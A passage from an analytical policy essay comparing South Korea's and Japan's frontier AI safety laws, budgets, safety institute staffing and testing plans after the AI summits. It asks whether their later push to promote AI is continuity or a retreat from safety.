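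Officials described the frontier duty as a world first. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister in charge of AI policy, told reporters that the ministry was not boasting and that the rule reflected "the most basic level of global consensus". The duty is a first only under a narrow definition, since the EU had applied safety duties to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Officials could still expect recognition for the rule while telling every company in the country that it did not yet apply to them.

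### Objections from both sides

The reaction to the South Korean law gives some idea of the burden it imposes. Lee (2025) reported in *S. Korea* that when the ministry announced the draft decree in late 2025, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent" and industry said it would harm competitiveness. Both complaints may be fair, because they may concern different provisions. Labelling AI-generated content affects many ordinary firms, while the frontier duty might affect a handful of foreign ones. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, criticised both the labelling requirement and the computing thresholds as blunt.

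In August 2026, the software lobby group BSA asked the ministry to defer a draft notice that would set binding rules for carrying out Article 32, because the government was still reviewing the Act as a whole. Companies don't usually lobby against rules that they expect never to apply to anyone. The ministry had said seven months earlier that the duty applied to nobody, but its decision to draft detailed rules suggests that it expected the duty to apply to someone.

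Some legislators think the law is too weak. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* ("From Managing High-Risk AI to Easing Labels: Some Ten Bills to Amend the AI Basic Act") (안, 2026) describes a bill that ten members of the Assembly introduced on 3 August 2026 to let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors argued that the current law has only general rules on high-impact AI and no adequate system for high-risk models. They overlooked or discounted Article 32, which suggests that the Assembly gives it little weight. The bill's lead sponsor belongs to the opposition, so the bill is not evidence of what the government itself believes.

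The government seems content with the existing duties. In November 2026, the presidential council on AI strategy decided that rules for companies should clarify existing standards rather than add new duties, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* ("AI Legislation to Put Amending Existing Laws First") (김, 2026). It made an exception for misuse that endangers life, physical safety or basic rights and that existing law can't handle. The council also wants a separate law on defence and national security, which the Basic Act excludes. The Act therefore doesn't cover the army's own systems, but a civilian model that helps a terrorist could still fall under Article 32.

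### Does a preference for soft law explain the difference?

A Japanese official could argue that the lack of penalties reflects Japan's practice of governing technology through "soft law", meaning guidelines and codes that nobody can enforce, and not a lack of concern about risk. The history supports this. Japan's draft guidelines of 2017 and its principles of 2019 were voluntary, and in 2021 an expert group at the economy ministry concluded that binding rules for AI in general were unnecessary for the time being. Japan therefore preferred voluntary rules before ChatGPT existed and before the fear of frontier models arose, so this preference can't be a sign that the fear was absent.

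Soft law can also change what companies do. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, an earlier version of the study by Habuka and Socol de la Osa, points out that firms may follow a code because they expect regulation later, that private contracts can refer to it, and that courts may consider it when deciding who is liable for an accident. Japan brought the Hiroshima principles for developers of advanced systems into its domestic policy through soft law, the form it usually prefers. In April 2024, several ministries published AI guidelines for business that included them.

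But Japan's preference for soft law isn't absolute. In June 2024, its parliament passed a law to open up the smartphone market, under which Apple or Google could be fined a fifth of the relevant sales for shutting out rivals. Tokyo was evidently willing to bind large American companies when it thought the harm was serious enough. On penalties, supporters of the soft-law explanation might reasonably reply that blocked app stores are a familiar problem with known victims, while no one could say in 2025 what a good rule on self-replicating models would look like.

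Japanese legal habits explain why Japan's AI Act has no penalties, but not which risks it leaves out. A law without penalties could still name biological weapons among its concerns, or tell a ministry to monitor models that evade oversight. The Act instead names crime, data leaks and copyright. These examples are better evidence of what its drafters had in mind than the lack of penalties is.

South Korean legislators turn to bills more readily than Japanese ones. 김 reports that members of the current Assembly introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term. A binding AI law is therefore less remarkable in South Korea than it would be in Japan, and the fact that the duty is binding is weak evidence of concern about frontier risk by itself. The drafters' decision to single out the largest models is stronger evidence, because a government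 and an Assembly that cared only about industry could have regulated just labeling and high-impact uses.

### What each government was willing to pay

Japan's documents contain nothing that a government unconcerned about frontier risk would have been reluctant to adopt. The Hiroshima code includes real frontier risks, but its wording is largely American, and Japan had no developer that the code would have burdened. Japan's government could have passed the same AI Promotion Act even if it had thought frontier risk negligible. This supports the premise that Japan's conviction about frontier risk was weak, but doesn't prove it, since Japan's limited reach over foreign developers could also explain a weak law.

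South Korea's Article 32 is harder to dismiss as evidence of concern about frontier risk. It turns part of what the companies promised in Seoul into a legal duty and requires them to report to a minister, though it omits the promise to hold back a model that no safeguard can make safe. This is more than Japan has required of anyone. But the South Korean government has so far given up little, because the duty applied to no model when it began, the fine is tiny and the law let the government claim to be first in the world. Article 32 is therefore evidence of some concern, but it does not yet show that the government would make significant sacrifices to address frontier risk. It would show this if the ministry issued the binding notice over the industry's objections, ended the grace period and applied the duty to a model that a powerful company wanted to sell in South Korea.

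## What the budgets show about promotion and safety

South Korea's frontier duty and Japan's AI Promotion Act have so far cost their governments very little. But both countries' AI budgets have grown enormously since the summits, and most of the money has gone to chips, models and the wider use of AI. In its proposal for 2027, South Korea's science ministry planned to spend 224 times as much on AI performance and infrastructure as on safety and trust. That ratio is weak evidence of indifference to safety, mainly because chips are so expensive.

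### Japan's two budgets a year

Most of Japan's safety money is in its supplementary budgets. Parliament passes an initial budget for the fiscal year, which runs from April to March, and usually adds a supplementary one in the winter. Ministries spend much of the extra money in the following year.

Japan's Cabinet Office summarises AI spending for each budget. The figures below come from its *AI関連の主要な施策について* for 2025, *経済対策におけるＡＩ施策について* for the 2025 supplementary budget and *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* for 2026. Items marked "not found" may still have received funding.

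| Japan, fiscal year | All AI spending (billion yen) | Computing power and domestic models (billion yen) | Safety and governance (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 2024, initial | 117.6 | Not found | Not found |
| 2024, supplementary | 165.3 | Not found | Not found |
| 2025, initial | 196.9 | 18.1 for national supercomputers; the rest not found | 0.6 |
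| 2025, supplementary | 438.0 | 360.5 | 24.0 |
| 2026, initial | 502.7 | 455.9 | 1.1 |
| 2027, request | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The two largest figures for computing and models are somewhat too high, because the Cabinet Office's heading for AI development also covers work such as research on future mobile networks. The totals leave out programmes where officials could not separate the AI part from the rest. The AI safety institute's budget is missing for every year.

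Most of the 2026 total, 387.3 billion yen, is to go to the economy ministry for one project, developing a foundation model for robots and other machines. Without that project, the initial AI budget would have fallen to 115.4 billion yen, well below the 2025 figure.

The safety items listed with separate amounts in Japan's 2025 initial budget cover disinformation, digital literacy and a study of AI governance. The largest is 150 million yen for literacy, and none funds the testing of frontier models. Safety spending appears to rise to 1.1 billion yen in 2026 only because of a change in classification. About 0.8 billion of that is for research on making generative models transparent and reliable, which the Cabinet Office had listed under research and development the year before. With this programme and the 0.3 billion yen for international cooperation added to the 2025 figure, comparable spending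 fell from about 1.7 billion yen to 1.1 billion.

The supplementary budget of late 2025 was a much bigger change. Its 24 billion yen for governance includes a "drastic strengthening" of the safety institute, safety rules for robots, help for Southeast Asian countries and technology against disinformation. The institute's funding comes from a 34.1 billion yen pool shared with other projects, and the summary doesn't show how much the institute gets.

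The Japanese foreign ministry's budget item for promoting governance based on the Hiroshima process is only 40 million yen. Standing can cost very little, so a small diplomatic budget is weak evidence of how much a government wants it.

A change of timing in Japan's 2026 budget could easily look like a loss of interest in AI safety. The Cabinet Office's summary of ministries' requests had 3.6 billion yen for making AI "appropriate", including new work by the safety institute, while the final budget had 1.1 billion for governance. But the economy ministry's (経済産業省) plan for the institute, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), explains that the government had brought forward its strengthening of the institute, which it funded with supplementary money. The plan runs from January 2026 to March 2027.

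Only parts of the 2027 budget request are available. In *令和９年度予算概算要求の概要* (2026), the Cabinet Office asks for 100.9 billion yen for a new programme on AI for particular industries. The programme would also assess the safety of high-performance AI, but the request gives no separate figure for this. A smaller line, for the government's expert panel and research under the AI Promotion Act, would rise from 91 million yen to 449 million. That line also covers plans to hold an AI summit in Japan, so it combines spending on safety and standing. The communications ministry (総務省) lists a platform for evaluating the reliability of AI among its priorities for 2027, but the amount was not found.

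In June 2026, the Takaichi government estimated that public and private investment in 17 strategic fields would exceed 370 trillion yen by 2040. This figure sometimes appears in discussions of Japan's AI spending, but the fields also include fusion energy, plant factories and games, according to News On Japan's *Takaichi Government Targets 370 Trillion Yen Investment Push*. The estimate is 10.5 trillion yen for AI that controls machines and 78.5 trillion for semiconductors. No parliament has appropriated the total, and companies would have to provide much of it, which some may never do. The safety institute's budget would be a tiny share of 370 trillion yen, but that share would not be meaningful.

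### South Korea's rush for chips

South Korea budgets by calendar year. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports the most useful figures on its safety budget, which came from the science ministry through Lee Ju-hee, a member of the National Assembly. Lee wants more money for safety, but she belongs to the ruling party and had no obvious reason to make the government look bad.

The totals for 2026 come from MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025), and those for 2027 combine the ministry's budget with growth rates reported in the press. An asterisk marks a figure worked out from a published percentage or description.

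| South Korea | All government AI spending (trillion won) | Science ministry's AI budget (trillion won) | Of which computing, models and data (trillion won) | Of which safety and trust (billion won) | Computing, models and data per won of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Not found | Not found | Not found | 0 | None |
| 2024 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | 36 |
| 2025 | About 3.3* | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
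| 2026 | 9.9 | About 5.1* | About 2.8* | About 20* | About 140* |
| 2027, proposal | About 16.5* | 9.4 | 6.1 | 27.4 | 224 |

Two reports support the estimate of 16.5 trillion won for 2027, and both lead to nearly the same number. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea eyes sharp boost in AI, future-tech funding in 2027 budget*, reports a planned rise of 67 percent across the government, and 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, reports that the science ministry's 9.4 trillion won is 57 percent of the total. The estimate for 2025 is rougher because it rests on MLex's remark that the 2026 budget "nearly tripled" the previous year's.

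The 27.4 billion won for safety covers model evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It also covers deepfakes, ethics and studies of AI's social effects, so the amount for frontier risk must be less. The ministry also plans to develop AI that detects hacking and defends networks, but seems to count this work under AI technology. A broader definition of safety would include some of that money.

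The largest new item is a project to build a frontier model that can compete with the best Chinese open models. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) as a shareholder, possibly through a special company, and participating firms must match it with private money. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, divides the sum into 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, the chips that train and run large models, and 800 billion for training data. 서 puts the chips more exactly at 3.85 trillion won and adds 25 billion for a programme to train specialists. These three items account for almost all of the project's money, and none is for testing the model.

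The project is due to start in March 2027, according to Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. It will run alongside a competition among domestic developers that the government started in 2025. In October, *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026) still described the investment as proposed. The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December with the ministry's AI total unchanged at 9.4 trillion won. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) puts the money for a top-tier model at 4.6 trillion won rather than 4.7 trillion, probably because of rounding. The final amount for safety was not found.

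### The safety share

The safety share is the money for safety divided by all the money for AI. For South Korea, the natural calculation uses the science ministry's 2027 proposal:

27.4 billion ÷ 9,430.8 billion = 0.29 percent.

For Japan, it makes sense to add the 2025 supplementary budget to the 2026 initial one, because ministries spend much of both in the same period:

(24.0 + 1.1) ÷ (438.0 + 502.7) = 25.1 ÷ 940.7 = 2.7 percent.

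Other choices are also defensible, and they change the answer a great deal.

| Budget | Safety money | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2026 initial | 1.1 billion yen | All AI spending | 0.22% |
| Japan, 2026 initial | 1.1 billion yen | All AI spending except the model for robots | 0.95% |
| Japan, 2025 supplementary | 24.0 billion yen | All AI spending | 5.5% |
| Japan, both budgets | 25.1 billion yen | All AI spending | 2.7% |
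| South Korea, 2027 proposal | 27.4 billion won | AI and the government's three "mega-projects" | 0.13% |
| South Korea, 2027 proposal | 27.4 billion won | All government AI spending | 0.17% |
| South Korea, 2027 proposal | 27.4 billion won | Science ministry's AI spending | 0.29% |
| South Korea, 2027 proposal | 27.4 billion won | Science ministry's AI spending except the 10,000 GPUs | 0.49% |
| United Kingdom | Not found | Not found | Not found |

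Japan's safety share varies by a factor of 25, and South Korea's by a factor of nearly four, depending on the budget total used. The largest South Korean total, 21.3 trillion won, comes from Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI and proprietary model* (2026) and includes a good deal of semiconductor policy. The two whole-government shares may also slightly understate South Korea's safety spending, because the science ministry's 27.4 billion won excludes any safety programmes in other ministries.

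On the preferred calculations, Japan's share is about nine times South Korea's. Japan's sum is also much larger, because a yen is worth several won. But Japan's budget heading covers governance in general, including aid to Southeast Asia and the diplomacy of the Hiroshima process. If the safety institute received only a small part of this shared funding, Japan's lead in work on frontier risk could be much smaller or even disappear.

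Britain would be the best comparison because it pressed hardest for work on frontier risk. But without the British institute's annual budget and a total for public AI spending that covers the same things as the Japanese or South Korean total, we can't tell whether Japan or South Korea spends little on safety by British standards. Staff numbers allow a rougher comparison. 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (September 2026) reported that Britain had 200 people working on safety evaluation, the United States 34 and South Korea six. Relative to population, Britain had about 25 times as many as South Korea.

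### Would a worried government spend a larger share?

If South Korea hired 200 evaluators, as many as Britain has, at 200 million won each, they would cost 40 billion won a year. The cost per evaluator is a generous guess that includes support staff and offices but not computing. Adding the full amount to the existing safety budget would raise the safety share only from 0.29 percent to about 0.7 percent. A critic would still call that share negligible, although South Korea would have one of the largest testing teams in the world.

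The price of the chips explains why the safety share is so small. At 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs, each costs about 385 million won, presumably including part of the cost of the servers. The whole safety budget would buy 71 of them. Doubling the chip order would lower the safety share from 0.29 to about 0.21 percent, while cancelling it would raise the share and make the government look more careful, even though safety work would be the same in both cases.

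Chips can also serve both promotion and safety. If the ministry set aside 100 of the new GPUs for safety tests, evaluators would get equipment worth more than the entire safety budget, but the accounts would still list it as infrastructure.

So the small share is weak evidence of how worried the South Korean government is. The small number of evaluators is better evidence, because hiring more would be cheap. It would cost about 40 billion won a year (*c* in the earlier inequality), roughly one percent of what the government plans to spend on the GPUs. A government strongly convinced of frontier risk should be willing to pay that. The ministry's 25 billion won programme for specialists at the frontier project is also a fairer comparison than the chips, since it too pays for people. That programme costs nearly as much as all the ministry's work on safety and trust.

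South Korea could reply that hiring, more than money, is the main obstacle, because people who can test frontier models are scarce and AI companies pay them far more than a public research institute can. There is some support for this in Japan, where the Liberal Democratic Party wants the country's institute to be free to pay more than civil-service salaries, which suggests that the ordinary pay scale is a problem there. But the South Korean government controls its institute's pay rules, and it has found ways around much harder shortages to build models.

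### Growth before and after the summits

South Korea's science ministry classified none of its 2023 budget as safety and trust, but did classify some of its 2024 budget that way. The government sent its 2027 budget to the Assembly at the beginning of September. If it followed a similar calendar for 2024, ministers planned most of that first safety money before the Bletchley summit, where South Korea agreed to host. That timing would be slight evidence against the status thesis, because hosting can't explain a decision made before anyone had announced the role. The evidence would be stronger if the money was for frontier models, but the available figures don't show how much was for ethics or deepfakes.

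After the summit, spending on promotion grew much faster than spending on safety. For each won it spent on safety, the ministry spent 36 on performance and infrastructure in 2024 and planned to spend 224 in 2027. 박 reports that from 2026 to 2027, safety spending was due to grow by 36 percent, or about 7 billion won, while spending on chips, models and data was due to grow by 116 percent, or about 3.3 trillion won. Safety did not lose money, so promotion hasn't displaced it in the strict sense, but safety accounts for very little of the increase.

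Yoon's government set the 2024 budget, and Lee Jae-myung's set those for 2026 and 2027. MLex's *South Korea's 2026 budget sets 206 percent rise in funding for AI* dates the jump in promotion to the first full budget after Lee took office, so the wider gap between promotion and safety can't show what Yoon's government believed when it hosted the summit. The best test would be the 2025 budget, which Yoon's ministers drew up in the months after the summit, but its safety figure is missing. This is a serious limitation, because a rise in 2025 that later governments failed to match would look like retreat, while a flat figure would suggest that the summit had changed nothing.

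Japan's spending can't be compared before and after the 2023 Hiroshima summit either, because the 2023 total and the 2024 safety figure are both missing. Total AI spending in the initial budgets rose by 67 percent in 2025 and by 155 percent in 2026. Safety spending in those budgets hardly grew, and probably shrank after accounting for the change of headings. But the supplementary budget then added 24 billion yen for governance, two and a half years after the summit.

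The timing fits poorly with the idea that Japan acted for status. A government that wanted only credit for Hiroshima had its best reason to spend on safety in 2023 and 2024, when other countries were watching. Yet the economy ministry admits that the institute's staff and budget had been "weak" since it opened in February 2024, and that the institute could not do its job adequately. Japan funded it better only later. A new wish for standing might explain the change, since the ruling party has linked a stronger institute to hosting another summit in Japan, but alarm at the models of 2025 or the practical needs of companies could also explain it.

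The economy ministry gives the last of these most weight. In its plan, it explains that companies will hesitate to use AI agents and robots if nobody can work out the cause of an accident, and its diagram of the project shows more private investment in AI as the final result. Part of the safety money in Japan's budget is therefore also meant to promote AI. The tests it pays for may be good, but the spending could be justified without any concern about frontier risk.

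### What the institutes can test

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the economy ministry's Information-technology Promotion Agency, had 30 staff in December 2025, according to the Liberal Democratic Party's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025) ("Emergency Proposal on Strengthening the AI Safety Institute"). The party called for 60, with Britain's institute as the model. It also wanted secondments from every ministry and a stable annual grant. I found no figure showing whether the institute has reached 60.

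South Korea's AI safety institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that the safety institute was short of staff when it opened. Its six evaluators are not comparable with Japan's 30 staff, because the South Korean figure counts only technical evaluators and the Japanese figure counts everyone. But Edaily reports that South Korea's institute has much less money and computing power than Japan's.

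The party's proposal has an ambitious goal, which is for the world's developers to commission the Japanese institute to test their frontier models before release. The party also wants the institute to get better at evaluating cyberattacks by AI. For now, the institute would rely on other public bodies and private firms for much of the technical work, so the party evidently did not think it could do that work alone.

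The work the government has funded is more modest. By March 2027, the institute is to produce one guide and one testing tool for AI agents, three sets of test data and a program for running the evaluations. The planned benchmarks cover security, agents, robots, bias, disinformation, leaks and "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Tests of agents and jailbreaks are useful against frontier risk, but the plan does not mention weapons, which the Hiroshima code covers, or loss of human control.

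South Korea's smaller team has gone further on weapons. In January 2026, it hosted a four-day exchange on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, convened by the US State Department. South Korea's AI Safety Institute (인공지능안전연구소) reports that it presented work on automatically generating test questions about such weapons, evaluating agents in a closed environment and software for large-scale red-teaming. The institute is likely to describe its own work flatteringly, and South Korea may also have accepted the American invitation to please an ally. But technical exchanges like this bring very little public recognition. Some people in the South Korean state take frontier risk seriously, whether or not their ministers do.

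The two institutes also held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*). Both governments had promised this sort of cooperation more than two years earlier, in the Seoul statement on safety science.

The South Korean institute may find it harder to get access to models than to get funding. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, told ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that companies do not invite it in just because it wants to evaluate them, and that the government would have to secure access through diplomacy and rules. The institute has tested models from the national competition and assessed AI services for the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly before they went into use, but these are mostly models well behind the frontier. Kim has asked the government for a test facility cut off from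 outside networks, so that a misbehaving agent could not damage other systems. He also warned that realistic tests of cyberattacks take more computing power each time, because the agent has to repeat a long task many times.

Ordinary uses of AI need evaluators too. South Korea is giving every resident free access to a chatbot and a public-service agent, at a planned cost of 250 billion won in 2027. That cost is nine times the safety budget, though it includes rent for about 2,000 GPUs. The Korea Economic Institute's *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (2026) notes that the country has yet to build the capacity to check how such systems affect hiring, credit and public services. If six people have to evaluate these effects as well, they will have less time to work on the risks from pathogens and runaway agents.

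The 4.7 trillion won project could give the institute access to at least one model. As a shareholder, the government could insist that the institute test the model before release, and it could fund the closed facility from the same budget. Either step would cost a tiny fraction of what the chips cost, but might delay a product that ministers are eager to announce.

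## Whether later promotion was continuity or retreat

South Korea hosted a summit on the dangers of frontier models in 2024, and two years later its government set out to build such a model. This is a retreat from safety only if the government's concern had risen by the time of the summit and has fallen since. To test the premise of matching priorities, we therefore have to compare a government's efforts before it took on its summit role (0), while it held the role (1), and now (2). In the table, *F* is the government's effort on frontier risk and *P* is its effort on promotion.

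| Pattern | Effort on frontier risk | Effort on promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | *F*₀ ≈ *F*₁ ≈ *F*₂ | The main priority at all three dates |
| Retreat | *F*₁ > *F*₀, then *F*₂ < *F*₁ | Takes staff, money or attention away from safety |
| Joint growth | *F*₂ > *F*₁ | *P*₂ > *P*₁ |

Effort means staff, tests, ministers' instructions and duties on companies, measured in absolute terms and not as a share of the budget. Under the status thesis, we would expect later promotion to be continuity. If promotion and effort both grew, that would count against the premise of matching priorities, but it wouldn't show that anyone had abandoned a commitment.

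### The baseline in 2022 and 2023

Japan's *AI Strategy 2022*, adopted that April, set goals for training specialists, making industry more competitive and coping with disasters and pandemics. It could hardly have covered chatbots that did not exist yet, so the ministers' statements to the AI Strategy Council in May 2023 are a better baseline. Those ministers mostly wanted Japan to use AI more, build its own models and lead on international rules, and their briefing paper had one line on weapons.

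South Korea's ambition to rank third in the world also predates ChatGPT. In December 2019, the government of Moon Jae-in, Yoon's predecessor, adopted a national AI strategy that aimed for third place in digital competitiveness by 2030. *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026) traces the state's habit of promoting industry back to the 1970s, when it picked winners in manufacturing. In the 1990s the state brought companies, universities and research institutes together, and South Korea became the first country to commercialise CDMA, a mobile-phone technology. By late 2022, Yoon was also proposing digital rules to the world. At Bletchley, his science minister wanted only as much safety as would not hinder development.

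Both governments therefore started with promotion as their main priority. They had done very little about frontier risk, but few governments had done anything about it by then.

### Japan revises its plan

Four ministers have been in charge of AI in Japan since the Hiroshima summit. Takaichi was responsible for it as science minister under Kishida, followed by Minoru Kiuchi under Ishiba and Kimi Onoda in Takaichi's cabinet. The main AI tasks then passed to Toshiharu Furukawa, whom the Prime Minister's Office of Japan announced as digital minister in a reshuffle on 17 September 2026.

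Japan's aims for AI changed much less than its leadership did. In October 2025, in her first policy speech as prime minister, Takaichi promised to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct*. Her party's April 2024 white paper on AI already had a subtitle about becoming the world's most AI-friendly country. The paper came out a month before the Seoul summit, while Kishida was still promoting the Hiroshima code abroad.

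Until the end of 2025, Japanese officials mostly treated safety as a way to get people to use AI. The Cabinet Office justifies the AI Promotion Act, which passed under Ishiba, by pointing out that Japan was slow to develop and use AI and that many citizens were anxious about its risks. In December 2025, the cabinet used the same reasoning in the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), which aims to manage risks in order to "dispel public anxiety". The plan puts cyberattacks at the end of a long list of risks, after hallucinations, bias and environmental damage. However, the cabinet did decide to double the safety institute's staff immediately, in line with the ruling party's proposal.

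Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, changed the emphasis of Japan's AI policy. On 18 May 2026, Japanese ministries held their first joint meeting on the growing risk of cyberattacks, with Mythos especially in mind. They adopted a package to protect companies in 15 sectors, including telecommunications, finance and medicine, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* (2026). By 21 June the government had released a draft revision of the whole AI plan, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, and the cabinet adopted it on 14 July. The first plan called for revisions about once a year, but this one came in under seven months. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* links the revision to the launch of Mythos.

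The table compares the first plan with the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026).

| Topic | First plan, December 2025 | Second plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | To be the most AI-friendly country in the world | The same |
| Cyberattacks | One risk among many | AI agents that find weaknesses, plan an attack, carry it out and revise it |
| Weapons | Not named | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive terrorism |
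| AI Safety Institute | Double the staff | Recruit more experts and test frontier models for threats to national security |
| AI Promotion Act | Put it into practice | Review it, because of the new risks |
| Dependence on others | Keep Japan's autonomy | Establish "AI Sovereignty", from minerals to software |

The new entry on weapons is part of a single item about crime and terrorism, with no explanation of how AI might help a terrorist. It is still a small but real change, because neither the AI Promotion Act nor the first plan mentioned weapons. The tests matter more. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Takaichi told her ministers on 10 July that the government had to be able to evaluate high-performance AI. She gave this as a reason to review the Act and strengthen the institute. No Japanese leader had asked for anything so specific in 2023.

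Promotion nevertheless takes up most of the second plan. The government wants every organisation in Japan to rebuild its work around AI, and is concentrating on robots and on systems made for particular industries. It has already given 180,000 of its own employees access to a generative AI service. To defend against cyberattacks, it also wants organisations to use frontier models to find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers exploit them. A Japanese official alarmed by Mythos can therefore conclude that Japan needs more access to models like it.

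The government also set earlier deadlines for promoting AI than for strengthening its governance. In October, it set up a council on AI and digital reform, replacing a digital reform council created in 2023 under Kishida, 春夏冬 reports. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary (not Seiji Kihara, who sat in on Kishida's meeting with Altman), chaired the first session on 22 October. By the end of the year, he wanted a picture of how AI will have changed Japan by 2030, principles for reforming regulation, and faster adoption. He left stronger AI governance, among other topics, until after the New Year, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, but told Furukawa to continue the review of the Act and the work on the safety institute. In late November, another government council began to discuss easing rules that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles, News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory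 Reforms to Promote AI* reported.

Hackers also gave the cabinet a more immediate reason to worry about security. Japan Today's *Takaichi vows swift response to wave of cyberattacks* reports that Takaichi called an emergency meeting of ministers after a wave of incidents affecting dozens of businesses. The package that followed in November included AI and cyber rescue teams, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026). Some of Japan's concern about cyberattacks may therefore come from ordinary hacking rather than frontier models.

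Later that month, the government outlined a new ambition to become the leading AI nation after the United States and China. It plans to put this goal and the aim of relying less on other countries for AI into its three main national security documents, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). In 2023 ministers had justified domestic models mostly by their benefit to industry, but the government now also presents them as a matter of defence and diplomacy.

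Japan's record since 2023 best fits the view that promotion and work on frontier risk grew together. Japan has long emphasized promotion, as the status thesis holds, but it now does more about frontier risk than it did when it chaired the G7. The main doubt is whether the review will change the law, and the government's timetable makes an answer before 2027 unlikely.

### South Korea's race for third place

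South Korea has aimed to be among the world's top three in AI under two presidents from rival parties, Yoon and Lee Jae-myung. Lee now heads a presidential council on national AI strategy, and his government's AI Action Plan pursues the goal through 99 action items in twelve areas.

Lee's government also raised the science minister to the rank of deputy prime minister. Bae Kyung-hoon, the minister since July 2025, previously ran LG's AI research laboratory. Ha Jung-woo, who became the council's standing vice chairman at the end of August 2026, had led an AI centre at Naver Cloud before becoming Lee's first presidential secretary for AI. According to The Diplomat (2025), LG and Naver both hurried to build language models after ChatGPT appeared. Bae and Ha very likely want South Korea to have its own models, and their experience should also help them understand what frontier models can do.

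At his first press briefing, Ha named three priorities: a place in the top three, faster adoption of AI by industry and government, and wider public access, according to Jie (2026), in *Korea’s AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push*. Safety was not among them. We would expect such a list two years later if South Korea had hosted mainly for standing, but a new official's first briefing is a poor guide to everything his office does. In November, Ha chaired the meeting at which the council adopted its cautious framework for AI legislation and created seven task forces, according to 박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*.

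The national competition to build a domestic model, which the government launched in July 2025, also shows that ministers cared about where a model came from. Competitors had to design and train a model from scratch. Draudt-Véjares and Lee report that Naver, the country's best-known developer, lost its place because it had used an image-processing component from Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The component's foreign origin was enough to exclude Naver, even if the component was safe.

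Security became more prominent in July 2026. The United States had briefly restricted exports of several advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5, and South Korean officials feared losing access to tools they needed for defence. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that Bae announced a plan on 16 July to develop a cybersecurity model before the end of the year. He warned that AI could find security flaws and exploit them "with ease". The ministry would further train existing South Korean models on security data and examples of vulnerabilities, then use the result in the public sector first. A model trained to find flaws could also help attackers.

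Four days later, Bae said that governments would increasingly try to control frontier models because "they're almost like nuclear weapons" (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). No other remark by a South Korean minister makes frontier AI sound so dangerous. But Bae was explaining why countries might refuse to share their models, and he concluded that South Korea should spend much more on building one. If he had mainly feared accidents, he would have said more about testing and safeguards.

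The case for retreat in South Korea is weak because the country had little safety policy to retreat from. At the time of the Seoul summit, it had no safety institute and no legal duty for frontier developers, and it now has both. The grace period before any fines comes closest to a retreat, but it delays enforcement of a duty that did not exist when Yoon was host. South Korea therefore also fits joint growth, although promotion has come first under both presidents and the growth in safety has been small. The country has only six evaluators, and the duty applied to no model when it took effect.

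### Four other explanations for promotion

Supporters of the status thesis say both governments later emphasized promotion because they had wanted it all along. Other possible explanations are a change in American policy, fear of losing access to foreign models, competition with China, and new leaders. We can test each of these by its timing.

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration put American dominance in AI ahead of the safety concerns of its predecessor. An ally following Washington would then have become keener on promotion and less interested in safety. But Tokyo and Seoul had already made promotion their priority. Japan also decided in December 2025 to double the staff of its AI safety institute, and South Korea put its AI law into force in January 2026. American policy may have made it easier for both governments to talk openly about promotion, but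 neither simply copied it.

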